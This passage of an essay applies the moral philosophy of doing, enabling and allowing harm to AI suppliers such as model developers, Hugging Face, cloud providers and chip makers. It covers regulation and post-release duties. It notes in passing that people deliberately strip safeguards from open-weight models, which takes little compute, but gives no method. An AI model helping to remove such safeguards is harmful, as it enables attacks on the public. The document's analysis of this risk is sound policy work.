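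Petropoulos and colleagues found thousands of versions of strong open models on Hugging Face whose safeguards have been deliberately removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. Some have legitimate uses. Security staff may need a model that will discuss attacks, and novelists may want one that refuses less. A weak model without safeguards can't do much that a search engine couldn't. Hugging Face would therefore do better to judge these files by what the model can do than to ban them all.

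Hugging Face can't study 3 million models, but it doesn't need to, because few of them are strong enough to matter and it knows which ones people download most. For those, it could ask for the developer's test results and require users to identify themselves before they download a version without safeguards. It already restricts some downloads this way. Researchers have to apply before they can download the biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks. The site also has a more basic duty to take down files advertised for break-ins or for making fake sexual images of real people, which would take nothing away from honest users.

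People could still find banned files elsewhere, so the replaceability argument has some force here. But many who would download a file from a familiar site won't search for it on an obscure one that might infect their computers. If Hugging Face keeps listing a model after credible warnings that people are using it to attack hospitals, it knows as much as the cloud provider that leaves the servers on.

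In late summer 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In September Fortune (2026) reported that the companies expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Nvidia has promised that the site will stay open to every developer's models and that users won't have to use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia mentions safety and model evaluation only as things its engineers can help improve, and makes no promise about models without safeguards.

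The purchase would give Nvidia more roles in the supply chain and a stronger interest in downloads. An earlier article in Fortune (2026) explains that people who download open models need somewhere to run them, which usually means Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is also Hugging Face's largest contributor, with more than 500 models. If the site slowed the spread of a dangerous model, it would also slow its owner's sales. But Nvidia could afford a far larger safety staff than Hugging Face could. Nvidia would also find it harder to claim, as a maker of general-purpose chips can, that it doesn't know what people run on them, because it would own the site where many of them choose their models.

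### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025. It excuses developers who release weights under a free and open licence from some documentation requirements, but they must still publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed.

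The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that several leading open models released between mid-2025 and early 2026, including gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, used between about 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴, roughly half the threshold. A model below the threshold counts as a systemic risk only if the European Commission decides to classify it as one. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code to help developers follow the Act. Özcan and colleagues note that, because developers can't easily monitor open models, the code encourages them to act before release and explain the risks to users.

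The Act rarely imposes a developer's duties on people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on those duties only if their extra training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who posts a version without safeguards has no duties as its developer, although other laws may apply to what people do with it.

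The United States has no federal law that limits the release of weights, and the reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 order no longer apply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and makes no exception for open weights. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risks before public release. The Next Web reports that the scheme does not yet cover open models.

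Open models need early review more than closed ones, because a company can still add a filter to a closed model or withdraw it if reviewers find a problem after release. CAISI does test open models, but it published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Z.ai put the weights online. By then the findings could help hospitals prepare, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

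## How much must a supplier give up to avoid enabling harm?

Some of the precautions described so far require little of a supplier. A chip maker can spend a few days asking about a large order, and a hosting site can take down a file advertised for break-ins. Others could cost a company much of its business or deprive honest customers of something they need. Barry and Øverland's ranking applies to such cases: people must give up the most to avoid doing harm, less to avoid enabling it, and the least to avoid allowing it. The same order applies once somebody is in danger. If Bill is bleeding at the bottom of the hill, Sue must give up the most to save him if she pushed the cart, less if she moved the rock, and the least if she only watched.

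Even the middle of this ranking is demanding. In one of Barry and Øverland's cases, a runaway cart is about to crush a man's limb. He can protect himself by removing a rock, but this would clear the way for a second cart to kill a stranger. Barry and Øverland think he clearly may not remove it, even though he will lose the limb. Woollard also thinks enabling harm is harder to justify than standing by, but doesn't find their verdict at all obvious, so agreeing on the ranking doesn't settle how much someone must give up.

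### Giving rise to cost

Barry and Øverland base the ranking on the idea that doers and enablers, unlike bystanders, "give rise to cost", meaning that the victim would not have been hurt without them. Bill would have been unhurt without Sue in Push and Remove, but in Stay Back he would have been hurt anyway.

In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry imagines a driver who has neglected to check his brakes and whose car is spinning towards you. He thinks you may kill the driver if that is the only way to stop the car from permanently disfiguring you. But it seems wrong to kill a bystander who carelessly failed to warn you, even if you needed the warning to survive. Although both were careless, only the driver put you in danger. Barry allows that a very wicked bystander may have to bear more than a slightly careless driver, because the bystander is more to blame.

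This explains why enabling harm ranks above allowing it. Barry and Øverland rank enabling below doing harm because enablers depend on a process that isn't theirs, such as a cart that was already rolling, and so have less control over whether a loss follows.

Enablers can be certain of not giving rise to a loss if they don't act. Sue can avoid giving rise to Bill's loss by leaving the rock alone, just as she can by leaving the cart alone. Enablers often lack control over whether a loss will follow if they do act, but this varies. If Sue can see the cart coming, she can be as sure that Bill will be injured if she moves the rock as if she pushes the cart. People who do harm can lack this control too. Someone who drops a bottle from a roof into a dark street does harm if it hits a walker, but has very little control over whether it will. Lack of control is therefore a good reason to expect less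 of many enablers, but not of all of them.

A cloud provider that checks its customers, monitors its machines and can close an account in minutes has a great deal of control. If Barry and Øverland are right about why enablers owe less, this provider owes almost as much as someone who does harm, and more than a chip maker that sells through wholesalers. That seems right, as long as we judge control at the moment of decision. Otherwise, a developer could owe less because it gave up its control by uploading the weights.

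### A chance of one in 10,000

Suppose a developer is about to release the weights of a new model. Its testers estimate a one in 10,000 chance that someone will use the model to kill 100,000 people in an attack that would be impossible without it. Probably nobody will die, but the expected number of deaths is 10.

The developer can't ignore such a small chance just because it falls below a fixed cut-off. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) explains why. If people could ignore any chance below one in 5,000, you could press a button that gives you a modest benefit and has a one in 10,000 chance of killing somebody. Some people might accept that, but you could also press the button if it had the same chance of killing a million people, which is absurd. The paper follows the philosopher Seth Lazar in weighing each possible outcome by its probability. On this method, the release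 counts as heavily as an act that is certain to result in 10 deaths.

How many lives must the release save to make up for that? Philosophers rarely put a number on how strict a duty is, and their verdicts give only rough limits. Most who believe in a constraint against harming think, as *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* puts it, that killing one person to save three is wrong but killing one to save billions is permissible. Purely for illustration, the table assumes that for each life lost, a person who does harm must save more than 100 lives, a person who allows harm must save more than one, and a person whose conduct falls in Barry and Øverland's middle category must save more than 10.

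| View of enabling | Lives saved per expected death | Chance 1 in 1 million | Chance 1 in 10,000 | Chance 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| A way of allowing | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Between the two | 10 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| A way of doing | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Depends on the case | 1 or 100 | 0.1 or 10 | 10 or 1,000 | 1,000 or 100,000 |

If clinics would use the model to save 300 lives, the developer may release it on the middle view or the view that enabling is a way of allowing, but not on the view that enabling is a way of doing. All three views permit the release if the chance of disaster is one in a million, and all three forbid it if the chance is one in 100. With these figures, the views disagree only when the chance is between about one in 33,000 and one in 330. Nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened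 to within a factor of 100, so the developer may learn more about what it should do from better testing than from a better theory of enabling.

A company's own losses count differently from its customers' lives. Barry and Øverland hold that people must ordinarily make modest sacrifices to save others in severe need, even when they had no part in causing the danger. Suppose the model would save nobody and withholding it would cost the company $50 million out of a yearly profit of $2 billion. The company should then withhold it, even if enabling harm is only a way of allowing it. If withholding the model would bankrupt the company, the view that enabling is a way of allowing might excuse a release, but Barry and Øverland's own view probably would not, given what they say about the limb.

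Some losses are better excuses than others. In a case by Peter Unger, a man called Bob has put most of his retirement savings into a Bugatti, and can save a child from a runaway trolley only by diverting it into the car. Barry thinks Bob must sacrifice the car, because he exposed his savings to undue risk by keeping them in a car he drives. But if Bob could save a child from an avalanche only by diverting it into the house that holds most of his savings, Barry thinks he could refuse unless others would compensate him. A developer that spends $300 million training a model before it tests for dangerous abilities has exposed its investment to undue risk, as Bob did with the Bugatti. A university laboratory that discovers an unforeseeable danger in years of ordinary research is more like the owner of the house, and a government that asks it to withhold the results should help to pay for them.

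A company's strong reluctance to make a sacrifice doesn't make the sacrifice too great. Lippert-Rasmussen has suggested that what people owe depends on how psychologically difficult the sacrifice is. Barry objects that a miser would then owe almost nothing and a generous person almost everything.

The number of suppliers also changes the calculation. Suppose the attack needs four new products (a model, a cloud service, a chip and a published method), and each would save four lives through its other uses. If each supplier takes responsibility for a quarter of the 10 expected deaths, it will compare four lives saved with two and a half lost, and go ahead. Together the products will save 16 people, but the attack is expected to kill 10. If any one supplier holds back, there is no attack, and the other three products still save 12. Dividing the deaths therefore misleads every supplier. Barry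 similarly argues that if Susan knows her load of poison is necessary to kill Sally, the fact that 99 other loads are also necessary does not weaken her duty. The supplier that can prevent the attack with the least loss should usually be the one to hold back. When the suppliers are competitors offering equivalent products, no single refusal prevents the attack, and the replaceability argument weakens each supplier's duty without removing it.

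### Counting only the outcome

Consequentialists think the developer should release the model if it will save more than 10 people, whether the deaths it leads to count as done, enabled or allowed. They agree with the first row of views in the table about other people's lives, but they would have the company give up much more of its own money. At $10 million a life, the developer should give up as much as $100 million to prevent 10 expected deaths, whether that is a twentieth of its profits or everything it has. It should also spend that much to prevent 10 deaths from a competitor's model, if it could do so as effectively.

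The consequentialist answer is useful in practice because it directs the developer to the facts that determine whether people live or die. It is less convincing when an action would save as many people as it harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trolley case of Kamm's in which five people are on each track. If harming people were no worse than failing to help them, a bystander could turn the trolley or leave it as she pleased, but Kamm thinks she clearly must leave it. To test enabling in the same way, suppose a rock shields five strangers from a cart, and moving it would instead shield five others from a second cart. Most people would probably say that the rock should stay where it is, and that a developer should not release a model that would save exactly 10 people and lead to the deaths of 10 others. If so, enabling harm needs at least a little more justification than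 allowing it.

Scheffler thinks people can't treat one another as responsible agents unless each attaches special importance to their own conduct. A consequentialist can accept a version of this because a developer knows its own model better than anyone else, so a rule that makes it especially careful about its own releases will probably save more lives than a rule that makes every company police all the others.

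### When nearly everyone enables something

A strong duty not to enable harm may seem to forbid most ordinary activities. Power companies supply electricity to burglars, and universities sometimes teach chemistry to people who use it to poison someone. The power company is easier to defend, since electricity runs ventilators and refrigerates medicines, and saves so many lives that supplying it would meet the requirement in even the strictest row of the table. A brewery is harder to defend because beer saves hardly anyone, and the brewer can be certain that some customers will drive home drunk and kill someone.

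One defence is that nearly everyone can expect to be better off in a society where sellers aren't held responsible for what every buyer does. An AI developer could argue the same way. If 10 expected deaths are spread evenly over eight billion people, each person faces a risk of one in 800 million, and many would accept that in return for what the model can do. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case of Kamm's called Ambulance. A town considers buying an ambulance whose onboard computer will make it impossible to stop for a pedestrian whenever running him over would save a greater number of patients. The ambulance would improve everyone's chance of survival, yet buying it seems wrong.

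The case shows that improving everyone's chances isn't always enough. But towns buy ordinary ambulances knowing that one may hit a pedestrian on its way to an emergency, and nobody objects. The difference is presumably that the strange ambulance kills by design. A brewer and a developer are like the town with the ordinary ambulance. Their defence still fails for people who bear the risk without benefiting, such as villagers who have no use for the model but could die in an epidemic that the model helped to start.

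People usually add further limits on what enablers owe. The most natural is foreseeability, which excuses a lecturer whose student uses what they learned in an ordinary chemistry course to commit murder. But it doesn't excuse the brewer, who can foresee drinking deaths from the statistics in newspapers, or an AI developer whose testers have reported the danger.

Specificity gives the brewer a better defense. He doesn't know which drinkers will drive, while a bartender may see a drunk customer holding car keys. The bartender can stop that customer by giving up one sale, so we expect him to. Harm to unidentified people, such as the 100,000 possible victims of the attack, is just as serious, but specificity changes how much a supplier must give up to prevent it.

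We should judge a supplier's contribution by how much it raises the chance of harm, because the amount supplied can mislead. A steelworks supplies more material for a bank robbery than the clerk who gives away the code to the vault, but the robbers could have bought steel anywhere, whereas the code lets them in. By this measure, a short paper may contribute more to an attack than a thousand servers.

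A safer alternative can make an otherwise justified release unjustified. Suppose the developer's model would save 500 lives and cause 10 expected deaths. That is 50 lives saved for each death, which is enough on the middle view. Now suppose the developer could instead release a version trained without virology papers, which would save 480 lives and cause one expected death. The developer then has to justify releasing the full model over this version, rather than over releasing nothing. The full model would save 20 more lives but cause nine more deaths, or about two lives saved for each death, so the middle view forbids releasing it. A consequentialist would still release it, because it would save a net 490 lives rather than 479.

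### The paralysis argument

Most people would also say that we needn't worry about harms nobody could have predicted. MacAskill and Mogensen think this exemption is surprisingly hard to defend, but that without it a constraint against harm would forbid almost everything we do.

The argument starts with a drive to the supermarket to buy milk. The car slightly delays other drivers, some of whom were going to conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. That child grows up, drives, and changes the timing of other births. An American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so roughly one new driver in 100 will be in a fatal crash. Over centuries, the trip leads to many deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and probably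 prevents about as many.

A consequentialist can let the two cancel out, but someone who thinks doing harm is especially hard to justify can't. The argument has these steps:

1. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it.
2. They are also stronger than the reasons to do good. You may not drive over one person on a narrow path to reach five others who are drowning.
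3. The reasons to do good yourself are no stronger than the reasons to let good happen. If you can save one person with a vial of medicine, or let someone else save five with it, you should hand it over.
4. Unpredictable harms and benefits are equally likely whether you go out or stay at home.
5. If you go out, you do the harms, and if you stay at home you only allow them.
6. So you have a stronger reason to stay at home, and in general to do as little as possible.

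Suppose the drive causes 100 deaths over the centuries and prevents 100. If someone who does harm must save 100 lives for each one lost, the lives saved make up for only one of the deaths, and the benefit of getting a carton of milk is too small to make up for the other 99. MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion that we should sit still as absurd, and think it shows that something is wrong with ordinary beliefs about harm.

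In reply to the objection that the crashes happen because of other people's choices, MacAskill and Mogensen argue that harm can count as ours in the relevant sense even when someone else carries it out. Their example is an arms trader who should refuse to supply a murderous dictator even though a competitor will. The example doesn't fully support their conclusion, because Barry and Øverland could explain it by saying that the trader enables the murders. But treating the drive as enabling harm, their middle category, doesn't remove the problem. If an enabler must save 10 lives for each one lost, the 100 lives saved make up for only 10 deaths, leaving 90. The problem disappears only if enabling harm is no harder to justify than allowing it.

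Another reply is that staying at home may also count as doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you don't merely allow her death. Staying at home also leads to a future with its own crashes, which would not have happened if you had gone out. MacAskill and Mogensen think cases like the earthquake are unusual, but admit they aren't completely sure their argument recommends keeping still. This is probably the argument's weakest point, because when nothing favours one option over the other, it is hard to believe that the future is our doing only if we drive.

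MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to accept that we may act if we aim to improve the very long-term future, for instance by preventing human extinction, because the benefits we aim at are then as large as the accidental harms. This would require people to devote practically their whole lives to posterity, which MacAskill and Mogensen consider less of an objection than most people would.

Charlotte Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, maintains that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is well suited to guiding action in the real world. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, addresses the paralysis argument directly. Her article *Letting Climate Change* suggests one reply. Present actions rarely have direct and inevitable effects centuries later, because somebody can usually step in before the harm arrives.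 A person who started the danger and could still stop it but doesn't is, in Unruh's phrase, letting herself do harm. Unruh argues that this is closer to allowing harm than to doing it, though harder to justify than ordinary allowing. If she is right, much long-term harm depends on what people do later, and doing nothing now is a poor way to avoid it.

This reply helps a government or a company more than it helps the driver. She will never learn which crashes trace back to her trip, so she will never have a chance to prevent them, but a company can keep records, study how people use its products and act on what it finds.

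The paralysis argument rules out one bad complaint against AI's suppliers. Releasing a model will surely lead, by some untraceable route, to the deaths of people not yet born, but so will opening a bakery. A critic needs evidence that harm is more likely if the supplier releases the model than if it holds back. The testers' estimate is evidence of that kind, and there is no similar evidence about the trip to buy milk.

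MacAskill and Mogensen's way out is also easy to abuse. They cite Nick Bostrom's calculation that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. A developer could claim that its model cuts the risk by a thousandth of that amount and so saves 100,000 lives, enough to pass every test in the table for a one in 10,000 chance. But if the model raised the risk by the same amount, releasing it would be wrong by the same enormous margin. Nobody can tell whether a model raises or lowers the risk by so little, just as nobody can tell whether open weights make an AI takeover less likely, so a developer shouldn't rely on such a claim to excuse a danger that its testers can describe.

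### After the product is out

A supplier that has already gone ahead may still be able to prevent the harm. Philosophers discuss this kind of situation using a case called Poisoner, in which a woman has put poison in a man's teapot and can still warn him before he drinks. If she keeps quiet, she only fails to act, but she will have killed him. Her silence therefore seems to count as both doing and allowing harm, and Ingmar Persson and Nathan Hanna have raised problems of this kind for the distinction between the two.

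Unruh thinks the woman should save her own victim before a stranger in the same danger, even if she hardly knew the victim, never meant to poison anyone, or put the poison in under pressure. Unruh's reason is that we are responsible in a unique way for our own actions, and could hardly think of ourselves as individual agents if we weren't. A supplier enabled harm rather than doing it, so on Barry and Øverland's ranking it must give up less than the woman to protect people now in danger, but more than a company that had nothing to do with the harm. Carelessness is enough to create such duties. Barry says that if you negligently knock someone into a pool, you must make very large sacrifices to save him, while someone who negligently ignored the sound of a struggle need not.

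These duties have a limit. In a case called Two Buttons, a woman has endangered five people and can save them by pressing a button that will kill someone else. Most people think she may not press it, even though pressing it would mean she had killed one person instead of five. Hanna suggested that we care most about the harmful act closest to the present. Unruh disagrees, because the verdict is the same if the woman considers the choice before she endangers the five, when that act is the closer one. Unruh thinks we object more to starting a new threat than to letting an earlier one continue. Likewise, a developer that regretted releasing a model may not send out a program to wipe every computer holding it, since some of those computers would be running clinics.

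Unruh also discusses agents who bar themselves from stepping in later, as a developer does when it releases weights. Such a developer can't take the model back, but it can still warn people, which is the least demanding remedy. If its testers find three months after the release that the model is better at break-ins than they had thought, they can tell the makers of vulnerable software within a day, and the public once a fix is available. Almost nothing could justify keeping quiet, since embarrassment and a lower share price are small losses compared with a hospital being shut down. How much a supplier can repair depends on what it still controls. A cloud provider can fix its service for everyone at once, while a developer of open weights can only publish a safer version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one. Most honest users will switch, but criminals will keep using the old version.

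A developer that can't repair its model can still help protect the people it has put in danger. Suppose spending $20 million on updating hospital computers and monitoring outbreaks would halve the chance of the attack in the example. That would prevent five expected deaths, at $4 million per death prevented. A furniture company that spent this money would be generous, but the developer owes it because releasing the model created the danger.

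The duty belongs to the company, not only to the people who made the decision. Unruh gives the example of a city council that once bought cheap, faulty switchboards for its railway. If the council fails to replace them years later, it lets itself do harm even if every councillor has changed, whereas a pressure group that never campaigned for new ones merely allows the harm. Likewise, a developer still has the duty after the team behind the release has left.

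Compensation comes last because it prevents nothing. On Barry's view, a developer whose release passed every test would still owe the victims something, just as Susan would owe Sally. But at $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths would come to $1 trillion, more than almost any company could pay. A promise to compensate the victims of such an attack is nearly worthless unless the developer arranges the money beforehand. An insurer who accepted the testers' estimate would have to charge at least $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the possible loss. If the developer won't pay that premium, it is asking the people it endangers to bear the uninsured risk.
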